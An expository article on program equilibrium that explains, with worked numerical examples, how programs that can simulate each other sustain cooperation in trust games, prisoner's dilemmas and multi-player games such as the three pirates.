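Without simulation, Left is better for Ben whatever Ana does, so he plays Left, she replies with Down, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. But if Ana simulates, Ben knows that she will play Up when he plays Right, which gives him 2. This creates a second equilibrium, in which Ana plays Up half the time and simulates half the time, while Ben mostly plays Right and plays Left with probability c/2. Ana gets 1 − c/2 and Ben gets 2, so she would be better off if everybody knew that she couldn't simulate. The original equilibrium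 also remains, unless somebody subsidises simulation, which leaves only the one that is worse for her.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the effect is the opposite. Ana never does worse than in the original game, and Ben never does better. For instance, if she has to guess a number that he picks, she wants to see it and he doesn't want her to.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose Ana proposes a joint project to Ben that would earn them 100 each. If he accepts, he puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password. Ana could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess sends her to prison. So without simulation she doesn't try, and they both earn 100. If she can simulate Ben, she could learn the password and earn 200, while Ben would end up with −10. If simulating costs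 less than the 100 she would gain, Ben turns down the project and neither earns anything.

This suggests that simulation can be too cheap as well as too expensive, and Kovařík and colleagues combine both problems in one game. Ana first decides whether to deal with Ben. If she does, he chooses between the joint project and a guessing game that is rigged against her unless she simulates. If she can't simulate, Ben would choose the rigged game, so she stays out. If simulation is free, she would win the rigged game and also steal the project's profits, so Ben stays out. But at a price of 101, it isn't worth simulating just to steal 100, though it is worth simulating to avoid losing 150 in the rigged game. In equilibrium, Ana simulates about a quarter of the time and Ben almost always chooses the project. She earns nearly 100 and he earns roughly 75. Ben gets less because Ana steals the profits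 whenever she has already paid to simulate.

### Finding the equilibria

Most games become easier to solve when the price of simulating, c, is low but positive. "Most" here means games with generic payoffs, which are random numbers with no exact ties. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when c is positive but low enough, no player in an equilibrium of such a game randomises among more than two options. If Ana simulates at all, she mixes simulation with one ordinary move, and Ben mixes his main move with one deviation. A computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table because there are few such combinations to check.

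"Low enough" means below the first breakpoint, a price at which the equilibria change in kind. In the trust game, 1/2 is a breakpoint because Ana stops simulating at that price. A game can have very many breakpoints. Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet in one of ten cafés, and each café is worth a different amount to them. For every group of cafés, the original game has an equilibrium in which they pick at random from that group. As the price of simulation falls, almost all of these equilibria disappear, each at a different price, which gives about a thousand breakpoints.

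Without generic payoffs, simulation doesn't make games easier to solve. To prove this, Kovařík and colleagues take an arbitrary game and attach it to a trust game, so that whenever Ben betrays Ana's blind trust, they must play the attached game. Ben still betrays her occasionally when simulating has a low price, so any equilibrium of the combined game must include an equilibrium of the attached one. Solving the combined game is therefore at least as hard as solving the attached game.

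### Learning the odds instead of the move

So far, Ana has learned Ben's exact move even when his program draws it at random. That is realistic if she controls the random numbers his program receives, as a simulator can in Cooper and colleagues' model. But if the program gets its random numbers from a source she can't reproduce, she can learn only how likely each move is. Game theorists call these probabilities a mixed strategy, and Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues call this weaker kind of simulation mixed-strategy simulation.

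They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors, played by robots. Ben could submit Uniform-bot, which picks one of the three moves at random when the match begins. Or he could pick at random among Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which always plays the same move. If Ana can't simulate, it makes no difference which method he uses. If she can, the result depends on what the simulation tells her:

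| Ben's method | If Ana learns the exact move | If Ana learns only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Submit Uniform-bot | She always wins | She learns that each move has probability 1/3, which doesn't help her |
| Pick one of the three fixed robots at random | She always wins | She always wins |

So mixed-strategy simulation reveals the random choices Ben makes before submitting a program, but not those the program makes afterwards. It is worth paying for only if Ana is unsure which program he has submitted, because in an equilibrium where Ben always submits the same program, she already knows its probabilities. For the same reason, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when mixed-strategy simulation is available.

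### Why Ben stops being trustworthy

In the trust game above, mixed-strategy simulation achieves nothing at any positive price. Suppose Ben plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Ana would still trust it after simulating, since she would still expect a profit of 0.98. The same reasoning applies to 98%, and it continues down to 50%, where trusting the robot pays her exactly 0. (The model assumes that she breaks ties in Ben's favour. If she didn't, he could choose 51%.)

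The 50% robot earns Ben 1.5 whether Ana trusts it blindly or simulates it first, compared with 1 for the fully honest robot, so he has no reason to submit anything more honest. Ana can then never find a robot worth more than 0 to her, so she can't recover the price of simulating. She therefore walks away without simulating, as she did before.

Ben could not make his robot less honest in this way when Ana learned its exact move, because she would see any betrayal coming and walk away from that match. When she learns only the probabilities, she has to accept or reject the whole mix of honesty and betrayal, and Ben can choose a mix that she will barely accept.

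Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues extend this result to every game in which Ben's robot sees Ana's move before it acts, as long as the robot never chooses a reply when another would be better for both players. In such games, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the original ones. Ben can program the robot to treat Ana as badly as possible after every move except the one he wants her to make. After that move, it gives her only what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no gain to offset the price of simulating.

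### What still works

Mixed-strategy simulation can help if Ana has an option between full trust and none. In the paper's example, payoffs are in thousands of dollars, and Ben's robot can't tell how far Ana trusts it:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ben is again tempted to make his robot less honest, but now he has a reason to stop earlier. If the robot cooperates with probability q, Ana expects to make 120q − 100 from full trust and 35q − 25 from partial trust. The two are equal when q is 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that, Ana would switch to partial trust when she simulates, and Ben's payoff would fall from about 29 to about 12. At 88.2%, she still expects a profit of about 5.9, which can cover the price of a simulation.

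In the resulting equilibrium, Ben usually submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Ana either partially trusts him without simulating, or simulates and then fully trusts the 88.2% robot but walks away from the defecting one. If simulating costs 2, then by the same kind of indifference conditions as before, Ben submits the defecting robot 8% of the time and Ana simulates about 31% of the time. She gets about 3.4 and he gets about 17.2, compared with 0 each if she could not simulate.

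The example works because partial trust offers Ana a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. With partial trust she could gain 10 or lose 25, whereas with full trust she could gain 20 or lose 100. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in a general class of games with this feature, provided that full trust is valuable enough to Ben.

Simulation can also help players who need to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose there are two identical trust games, and Ana and Ben get nothing unless they choose the same one. In each, Ana gets 1 if Ben cooperates, whether or not she trusts him, so the slightest chance of betrayal makes her walk away. That leaves Ben 1 worse off if he was going to cooperate. Ben does best with a robot that always cooperates, but he picks at random which game it will play. Ana can pay c to simulate the robot and find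 out. Guessing would earn her 1/2 on average, so she always simulates if c is below 1/2, and Ana gets 1 − c and Ben gets 1. Without simulation, every equilibrium gives them 0 each.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also use this game to prove that it can be very hard to tell whether simulation helps. They add a third game for the players to choose, based on the puzzle of whether you can pick k people from each of two groups so that everyone picked from one group knows everyone picked from the other. If you can, the third game lets Ana and Ben earn 1 each without simulation, so simulation doesn't help. If you can't, simulation raises their payoffs from 0 to 1 − c and 1. So anyone who could always tell whether simulation helps could also solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of difficult search problems. The 2023 paper has a similar result for simulation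 that reveals the exact move.

Both players are sometimes better off when Ana learns less. In the joint project, Ben's robot can choose the password at random. With mixed-strategy simulation, Ana then learns only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely, so the profits are safe. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues add such a password to the game with partial trust and let Ben refuse to play. Ben refuses if Ana can learn the exact move, because she can then learn the password too. If she can learn only the probabilities, there is an equilibrium in which both players profit.

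## What changes with three or more players?

When only Ana could simulate, her simulations never started further simulations. Suppose now that a third player, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben, and that every program can run the others without penalty. With probability ε, a natural extension of the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without running anyone. Otherwise, it runs both opponents and cooperates only if both cooperate. Each call can now start two more calls instead of one, so the calls form a tree rather than the chain they form with two players.

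### Why two simulations are too many

A two-player program that runs both itself and its opponent has the same problem. When ε is below 1/2, its tree of calls ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). The average number of calls grows by a factor of 2(1 − ε) with each layer, so with ε = 0.1 the tenth layer averages 357 calls.

Cooper and colleagues derive the limit one layer at a time. Let f(t) be the probability that a tree ends within t layers of simulation. Then f(0) = ε, and for a larger t,

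f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) × f(t − 1)²

If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). Since f(0) is below this bound, every later value stays below it. With ε = 0.1, the values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107, 0.1110, approaching 1/9, or about 0.111.

That is the chance that one program's tree ends. In a match, each of the three submitted programs grows its own tree, and the chance that all three end is only 1 in 729.

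Raising ε to 1/2 would again end every tree of calls, but programs would then cooperate without simulating anyone half the time. More players require a higher ε. With four players, each call can start three more, so ε must be at least 2/3, and with ten players it must be at least 8/9.

### Simulating one opponent at random

Ana's program could instead pick one opponent at random and run only that opponent's program. Cooper and colleagues try this in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

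Suppose all three programs cooperate blindly with probability ε, and otherwise run a random opponent and copy its move. Ana then switches to a program that defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that Ben's program now defects, which is the same for Cleo's. Ben's program runs Ana's with probability (1 − ε)/2 and Cleo's with the same probability, so

p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

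Ana gains 1 when her own program defects and loses 1 for each of the other two programs that defects. If her program defects with probability q and each of the others defects with probability p, her average gain is q − 2p, which is zero or negative as long as ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.1, Ben's and Cleo's programs each defect about 82% of the time against a program that always defects, so Ana would average 2.36 if she submitted one, instead of the 3 she gets when everyone cooperates.

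The players could also form a ring in which Ana's program simulates Ben's, Ben's simulates Cleo's, and Cleo's simulates Ana's. The same kind of calculation shows that the ring deters defection for ε up to about 0.38.

In both arrangements, a defection spreads from program to program with no record of which one started it. The missing record causes no problem in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, because the only way to punish is to defect, which hurts all the other players regardless of who defected first.

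### When the punisher must know who defected first

Cooper and colleagues also describe a game in which it matters who started a defection. Ben and Cleo can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to the others. Ana can leave them alone or fine one of them, which transfers 3 from that player to the other.

If Ben and Cleo cooperate and Ana fines nobody, everyone gets 6. Ben can gain 5 by defecting. A fine would lower his payoff by 3, and losing Cleo's cooperation would lower it by another 3. Neither punishment alone would deter him, but both together would.

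Now suppose that ε = 0.1, that Cleo's program copies a simulation of Ben's, and that Ana's program simulates one of the other two at random and fines its player if it defects. Ben submits DefectBot. Cleo's program defects in 90% of matches, which lowers his payoff by 2.70 on average. Ana's program runs Ben's in 45% of matches and fines him. It runs Cleo's in another 45%, and nine times out of ten that simulation also returns D, because Cleo's simulated program has copied Ben's. Ana's program then fines Cleo and gives the money to Ben. He pays a fine in 45% of matches and receives one in 40.5%, so the fines lower his payoff by only about 0.14 on average. He loses 2.84 in total and gains 5.

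Ana's program cannot deter both opponents by simulating one more often than the other. To deter Ben, the probability of simulating him would have to exceed the probability of simulating Cleo by at least 2/3, and deterring Cleo would require the reverse. Fining the player that Ana's program did not simulate fails for a similar reason. Her program needs to observe both opponents and which of them defected first.

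### Giving every program the same random numbers

The tree of simulations keeps growing because each branch has to wait for its own low random number. Cooper and colleagues make every branch wait for the same one. Their program, the correlated ε-grounded πBot, works as follows:

1. Every submitted program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. The program finds the first number below ε and counts the numbers before it. This count is T, and the program is on time step T + 1.
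3. If T is 0, the program returns its opening move without simulating anything.
4. Otherwise, it runs all three programs, including its own copy, once for each earlier time step. To put them on an earlier time step, it gives them the shared list with its first entries removed.
5. It arranges the results into a history, with the earliest time step first, and returns its strategy's reply to that history.

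Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.04, 0.77. The first number below 0.1 is the third, so T = 2 and the submitted programs are on time step 3. Ana's program first removes two entries and runs all three programs with the list that now begins with 0.04. Because that number is below 0.1, each program returns its opening move. Ana's program fines nobody, and the other two cooperate.

Ana's program then removes only the first entry and runs all three programs with a list that begins 0.31, 0.04. These programs have T = 1, so each runs all three on the list that begins with 0.04. All three cooperate there, so each program cooperates. Ana's program now has a two-step history with no defections, so it fines nobody. Ben's and Cleo's programs do the same calculation with the same list and also cooperate.

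No branch continues past 0.04, because any program whose list begins with that number stops. A simulated program also can't detect that it is being simulated. The list that begins 0.31, 0.04 looks like the list in a real match with T = 1, and it doesn't show how many entries a simulator has removed.

In the game with fines, Ana's program can deter Ben and Cleo by fining the first player who defected. Ben's and Cleo's programs cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. The table shows what happens with the same list if Ben submits DefectBot.

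| List begins with | Time step | Ana's program | Ben's program | Cleo's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | Fines nobody | D | C |
| 0.31 | 2 | Fines Ben | D | D |
| 0.62 (the real match) | 3 | Fines Ben | D | D |

Cleo's program defects on time step 2, but the history shows that Ben's had already defected on time step 1, so Ana's program fines the right player. Ben earns 5 in this match instead of 6. He earns 11 if the real match is on time step 1, which happens 10% of the time, so DefectBot earns him 5.6 on average. He could also cooperate at first and defect from a later time step, but this doesn't earn him more than always cooperating either, as long as ε is at most 1/6.

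### Running the same simulation only once

The calls always end, but there can be very many. In the example, each submitted program makes 15 calls: three with the list that begins with 0.04, three with the list that begins with 0.31, and nine more inside those last three. With three players, the number of calls is 4ᵀ − 1, which is over a million when T = 10. Each extra time step multiplies the number of calls by about 4 and its probability by 0.9, so the average number of calls is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

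Most of these calls repeat an earlier one. There are only three programs and T shortened lists, so at most 3T calls are distinct. If the first call of each kind stores its result in a table (memoization), later identical calls can look it up. The average running time is then finite, and it grows only as a power of 1/ε as long as the programs' strategies are quick to compute.

When code is hidden, the simulator would have to keep this table, since no program can look inside another's calls. The programs shouldn't be able to read the table or measure how long a lookup takes. Otherwise, Ben could write a program that used this information to guess whether it was being simulated.

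### Why programs shouldn't draw private numbers

Ana's program can fine the right player because all three programs find the same history. Private random numbers would remove that guarantee. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, each program also receives a private list of random numbers. When Ana's program runs Ben's, it doesn't have his list, so it has to supply its own, and Cleo's program does the same. If Ben's program used these numbers, Ana's and Cleo's simulations of it could produce different moves for the same time step, and his real program might make a third.

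The special call described earlier prevents this by returning a marker if a simulated program has read its private numbers. All the programs get the same marker at the same place in the history, and their strategies can treat it like a defection. Cooper and colleagues replace only the moves that depend on private numbers, so the rest of the history stays visible and the players don't have to use strategies that punish forever.

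Oesterheld gave Filan an example of why a player might need to punish private randomness. Suppose there are 20 things to steal and a thief picks one at random. If the only defence is to catch the thief at that one, simulating the thief with different random numbers doesn't help. Filan thought players would find it hard to coordinate on this punishment, because someone could reasonably regard their private random numbers as their own business. Oesterheld agreed this was a fair point, and said that private randomness does no harm in some games, so there may be no need to punish it.

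The shared list causes a problem if Ben's program uses it to choose a password, because the other programs can work out the password. Oesterheld answered that a player who used the password to steal would be punished. Filan added that the theft might instead be part of the equilibrium the players had picked.

Punishers sometimes need private numbers too. If the best way to punish Ben is to act unpredictably, Ana's and Cleo's programs can't take their moves from the shared list, because Ben's program can read it. The proof by Cooper and colleagues lets the punishers use their private lists instead. Their moves then appear in simulations as markers, but the history shows that Ben deviated first, so the other programs don't treat the punishers as new offenders.

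### A repeated game with its whole history

These programs play an imagined repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff in the program game is ε times their average total payoff in the repeated game. If ε = 0.1 and every player gets 6 per round, for example, the repeated game lasts 10 rounds on average. Each player's total then averages 60, so their average payoff in the program game is 6.

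This is true even if one player submits a completely different program, as long as the match still ends. If nine numbers come before the first low one, whatever that program does counts as its move in round 10. So if no player can profit by switching strategies in the repeated game, no player can profit by submitting a different program either.

Oesterheld's earlier program could only reply to the opponent's last move. The correlated version sees every earlier move by every player, including its own, so it can also play grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove their folk theorem. For any number of players and any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, some correlated ε-grounded πBots form an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if ε is small enough.

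The proof starts with a fixed sequence of moves, one for each player on each time step. The average payoffs from these moves, weighted by how likely each time step is to be the real one, equal the desired payoffs. Cooper and colleagues choose the sequence so that the average from any time step onward also stays close to those payoffs, so following the rest of the plan is never worse for a player than being punished. If a player deviates, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on.

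The shared list also allows some payoffs that independent random choices can't produce. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want to eat together, but Ben and Cleo prefer different restaurants. All three programs can choose Ben's restaurant on odd time steps and Cleo's on even ones. Since the list puts them all on the same time step, they always meet. If each program picked a restaurant independently at random, they would often end up apart.

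### What the rules must allow and the players must agree on

None of this requires programs to read each other's code. It also doesn't need probes or call replacement, because every simulation runs the actual players' programs against each other. But besides being able to run each other, programs must take their random numbers from lists that a simulator can shorten and pass on, and they must all receive the same shared list. The simulator must also be able to tell whether a program has read its private numbers, and it needs to store results so that the programs finish in a reasonable time.

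The players themselves must also agree on a lot. Filan worried that the scheme would depend on everyone tracking time in the same way. It also isn't obvious which of the many public sources of random numbers people would choose, or how they would turn it into a test for "less than ε". Oesterheld accepted that this is a drawback the original ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have.

If players use different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the folk theorem no longer covers them. Suppose Ana uses 0.1, Ben uses 0.05, and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.07, 0.44, 0.02. Ana's program sets its time step to 3, because the third number is the first below 0.1. Ben's sets its time step to 5, because the fifth number is the first below 0.05. All calls still end at 0.02 at the latest, but because the time steps differ, the two programs aren't playing the same repeated game.

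The match can also end if one player submits a program of another kind. Cooper and colleagues prove this for programs that don't call themselves, make finitely many direct calls to the others, and remove at most a fixed number of entries from the list with each call. Without the limit on removals, a program could keep skipping the low numbers at which the others would stop.

If the players use different random sources, their programs still halt, but their moves are no longer coordinated. Oesterheld first told Filan that the programs would stop when both sources gave a low number. He later corrected this in a note to the transcript, saying that each program would simulate an entire repeated game using its own source, so the moves in the real match would be independent. Programs without a shared source can sustain fewer outcomes, as Cooper and colleagues show with a game between three pirates.

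The players could also build the shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random sequence in their program, and that the programs add the sequences together and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Ana's first number is 0.41, Ben's is 0.86 and Cleo's is 0.35, the total is 1.62 and the first shared number is 0.62. Ben can't influence the result as long as Ana and Cleo choose at random and he can't see their numbers first, because every shared number is equally likely whatever he picks. When code is hidden, the programs would also need a way to learn each other's sequences, for example from an organiser who published them after everyone had submitted.

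### A shared signal for each layer

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) made several simulations stop together before Cooper and colleagues did. They studied players with private information. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory, and the first doesn't know how strong the second's army is. The second country could prevent the war by letting inspectors in, but this would also reveal a weak point to attack, so it wants to reveal its strength only if the first will keep to a peaceful deal.

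These programs decide whether to disclose information and what move to make. A program checks whether the others disclose and play their part in the agreed plan. If they do, it does the same, and if not, it usually punishes them. Every check can start several more, so the number of calls grows exponentially, as in the tree with two opponents.

To end these calls, a shared device keeps track of how deeply nested each one is. It draws one random number for each layer, and every call in that layer can read this number and the next layer's. When two consecutive layers both have numbers below ε, the programs there disclose and follow the plan without further checks. A program cannot see which layer it is in, because that would reveal whether it was in the real match.

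DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may be able to gain a little by deviating. The most a player can gain is the game's highest payoff multiplied by [1/(1 − ε)² − 1]. That is about 2% of the highest payoff when ε = 0.01, but 23% when ε = 0.1, so ε needs to be quite small.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the device does something their own programs must do by shortening the shared list. Their programs also need a longer history, because a single move gives them less information than the exact probabilities that DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can see.

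### One simulation for everybody

In a third approach, the players share the simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that simulates the whole match and shows the result to all the players' agents before they move.

A single simulation would not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, an agent that has watched a simulation can conclude that it is in the real match, where defecting has no consequences. So the simulated agents need the device as well, and so do the agents in their simulation. To keep this from going on forever, the device refuses to simulate with some small probability, say 1%:

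```
joint_simulation:
    with probability 1%: history = empty
    otherwise: history = joint_simulation
    show history to every agent and ask each for a move
    return history with these moves added
```

Only the moves in the outermost match affect the payoffs. Each layer starts at most one further layer, however many players there are, so the layers form a chain rather than a tree. In the example, the chain has 99 simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device.

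The deepest simulation starts last but finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real match corresponds to the last. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game with the device is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game that continues after each round with probability p, the probability that the device simulates. In the device game, only the last round's payoff counts, and round k is the last with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). In the repeated game, every round's payoff counts, but round k takes place only with probability pᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying the repeated game's total payoff by 1 − p to get an average per round gives each round the same weight in both games. Folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply directly to the device game, with any number of players.

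The same reasoning works from the point of view of an agent choosing a move. It can see how many simulations lie beneath it, but not how many matches lie above it. If the device refuses 1% of the time, the agent should assign a probability of 1% to being in the real match, whatever it has seen so far. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when someone may face the same situation several times without remembering it. Most of their methods give the same answer here, because only one decision in the whole process is made by an agent that has seen, say, exactly seven nested simulations.

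A fixed limit on the number of simulations brings back the problem of a known last round. Suppose the device simulates with probability 80% at each of three levels and then never again. This is equivalent to a four-round game whose rounds count for 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 51.2% of the payoff. An agent that has seen three simulations must be in the real match, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels as before. In some other games, cooperation is possible even with a fixed number of rounds.

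Someone also has to run the device. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of two donors who authorise a trusted third party to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Each donor submits a program that receives the amounts from the nested simulations and returns an amount to give. The programs get no other information, so they can't tell a simulation from the real donation. If the programs had to send the money from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build a convincing copy of the banking system. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the players might use cryptography to run the simulation together, without a third party, so that nobody learns anything if one of them cheats.

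They expect the device to help in practice even though the folk theorem also allows bad outcomes, because players would normally have to agree to use it and would do so only if they all expected to do better with it. But this still allows unfair deals. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Ana could insist on defecting whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect forever if Ben doesn't cooperate every time. With a 1% chance of refusal, Ben would get about 2.7 and Ana about 3.1. Ben would still agree to use the device, because he would get only 1 without it.

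## Which outcomes stay out of reach without shared randomness?

The schemes for three or more players mostly depend on something the players share, such as a list of random numbers or a simulation device. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share nothing like this, and each program receives only a private list of random numbers. For this case, Cooper and colleagues adapt their program to use its private list the way it previously used the shared one, and they call the result an uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot.

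These programs still halt, but they no longer work from the same history. Suppose ε = 0.1, Ana's list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.04, and Ben's begins 0.47, 0.02. Ana's program is on time step 3 and simulates Ben's with her numbers, while Ben's program is on time step 2 and simulates Ana's with his.

Oesterheld explained to Filan how a player, Alice, could exploit the lack of shared randomness. Suppose that in my simulation you and I both catch Alice defecting and punish her together, while in yours everybody cooperates. In the real match, I then punish Alice and you cooperate, an outcome that neither simulation contained. If punishing her takes both of us, she gets away with defecting.

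Filan suspected a different problem, that a player who sees someone abandon the plan can't tell whether they are punishing an earlier defection or defecting first. Oesterheld didn't think this was a problem, because the simulation that shows Cleo's program defecting also shows the earlier defection it was responding to. The problem arises when the real programs have to act at the same time.

### Three pirates and 30 gold pieces

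Cooper and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which three pirates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, divide 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, the first two defectors in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo get 14 each and everyone else gets 0.
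- A single lawyer can't enforce anything. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Any two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by hiring lawyers, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers the outcome in which all three cooperate. A shared list is also enough to sustain this outcome. Each program cooperates until someone deviates and then hires a lawyer. A deviator gains at most 4 if the first deviation is at the real time step and loses at least 1 if it is earlier. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so deviating brings no expected gain when ε is at most 1/5.

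With private lists, Ana can profit by submitting a program that checks the number just after the first low one on its list. Her program defects if that number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise. When another program shortens its list for a simulation, it removes only numbers before the low one, so Ana's program checks the same number in every simulation that Ben's program runs. Ben sees her program defect on every time step or on none, so simulating more time steps doesn't help him.

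Ben and Cleo therefore each see a defection with probability about 3/4. (The exact figure is slightly lower because a program on time step 1 sees nothing.) These events are independent of each other and of whether Ana's program defects in the real match.

Suppose Ben and Cleo respond to a defection by hiring lawyers. Both see one with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and Ana then gets 9. In the other 7/16 of matches there is at most one lawyer, so she gets 14 if her program defects and 10 if it cooperates, or 13 on average:

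9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

Now suppose they respond by defecting. Ana's program defects in 3/4 of matches and gets 14 each time, because she comes first in the order. When it cooperates, she gets 10 if neither of the others saw a defection, which has probability 1/16, and 0 otherwise:

3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 ≈ 10.66

Either way, Ana gets more than the 10 she would get from cooperating. Mixing the two punishments doesn't help Ben and Cleo, because she still gets at least a weighted average of these two payoffs.

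The probability of 3/4 is well chosen. The table gives Ana's payoff for several probabilities of defecting, without the small correction for time step 1.

| Ana defects with probability | Others hire lawyers | Others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

If Ana's program defects often, Ben and Cleo can deter it by hiring lawyers, because they will then usually hire them together. If it defects rarely, they can deter it by defecting, because one punisher is enough to take away the 10 Ana would otherwise get when her program cooperates. Neither punishment works if her program defects between about 69% and 88% of the time.

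### Which outcomes ε-grounded programs can reach

The condition in the general theorems about private lists is close to what the pirate example illustrated. Suppose a player deviates from a planned outcome with probability q. For each move the deviator might make, the other players fix a punishment in advance. Each of them then carries it out with probability q, independently of the others and of whether the deviation actually happened. The outcome meets the condition if, for every player, some choice of punishments makes every deviation unprofitable at every q.

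Cooper and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of uncorrelated ε-grounded programs passes this test. Conversely, if deviating always lowers a player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of q, programs with a small enough ε can reach the outcome. (Their statement of this result gives the margin the opposite sign, but the proof works only if it is a loss.) The borderline case, where deviating leaves a player's payoff roughly unchanged, remains undecided.

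The test can also allow a player to mix moves. In the earlier trust game, Ana sends Ben money and he is charitable slightly more than half the time. Ben's program can do this by being charitable on odd time steps and greedy on even ones. Ana's program keeps the money only if the last move it saw from Ben's program was a greedy one on an odd time step. With ε = 0.1, Ben gets about 2.95 by following this pattern and 2.11 by always being greedy. Private lists don't prevent this outcome because Ana is the only punisher, and her punishment lowers Ben's payoff enough to deter him from extra greed even when it comes in the wrong match.

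The timing of punishments doesn't matter in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. Uncorrelated ε-grounded programs can reach any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

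The game with fines is one example. Ben gains 5 by defecting, and he loses 3 if Ana fines him and 3 if Cleo stops cooperating. If he defects with probability q, each of them responds with probability of at least q(1 − ε), so his average gain is at most

5q − (3 + 3)q(1 − ε) = q(6ε − 1)

This is negative when ε is below 1/6. Ben loses 3 to Ana and 3 to Cleo whether or not the two losses fall in the same match, so his average is the same as with a shared list. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, each player either gives 3 or takes 1, so the game is also additively separable, which is why two ε-grounded FairBots don't need a shared list.

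The pirates' payoffs don't separate in this way, because a second lawyer is worth far more than the first.

### Running an opponent twice

A different kind of simulation can sometimes reach an outcome that ε-grounded programs can't. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a harsher trust game. Ana has 3 and can keep it or send it to Ben, which doubles it to 6. Ben can then keep all 6 (greedy) or return 4 and keep 2 (fair).

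| | Ben is greedy | Ben is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Ana sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

The players want Ana to send and Ben to be fair. Suppose Ben is greedy with probability q, and Ana keeps the money whenever a single simulation shows him being greedy. She then sends with probability 1 − q, and he gets

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

This is more than 2 for any q below 1/2. At q = 1/4, he gets 2.25. He gains 4 by being greedy when Ana sends, but her only punishment lowers his payoff by 2, so catching him about as often as he is greedy isn't enough to deter him.

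Ana's program can catch Ben more often by simulating his program twice with independent random numbers and sending only if both simulations are fair. Ben then gets (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which equals 2 − 6q² + 4q³ and never exceeds 2. At q = 1/4 he gets 1.69. If Ben submits a program that is always fair, the two programs are in equilibrium, and Ana gets 4 and Ben gets 2.

Two simulations per call usually create a tree of calls that may never end. They don't here because Ben's program doesn't simulate anything. Ben doesn't need to check on Ana, because she gains nothing by keeping the money when he is fair. An ε-grounded program can't divide the work this way, because it always follows the same scheme. Oesterheld told Filan that if one player does all the simulating, that player's program could run the other's 10,000 times.

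### What counts as simulation

Cooper and colleagues determine what simulationist programs can achieve in general. A simulationist program uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs. This excludes text-reading programs like Spy. A simulationist program may still choose any random numbers for the runs.

With three players, two programs can together detect whether the third's code matches a given text, even if neither compares texts itself. Suppose Ben's program runs its first opponent on its second opponent and a stored program X. Ana's program runs Ben's, giving it a text-comparing program as its first opponent and Cleo's program as its second. Ben's program then runs the text comparer on Cleo's program and X, and plays the result as its move. That move depends on whether Cleo's code matches X, so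 Ana's program could respond differently to two versions of Cleo's program that behave identically. The definition prevents this by forbidding Ana's program from supplying the text comparer.

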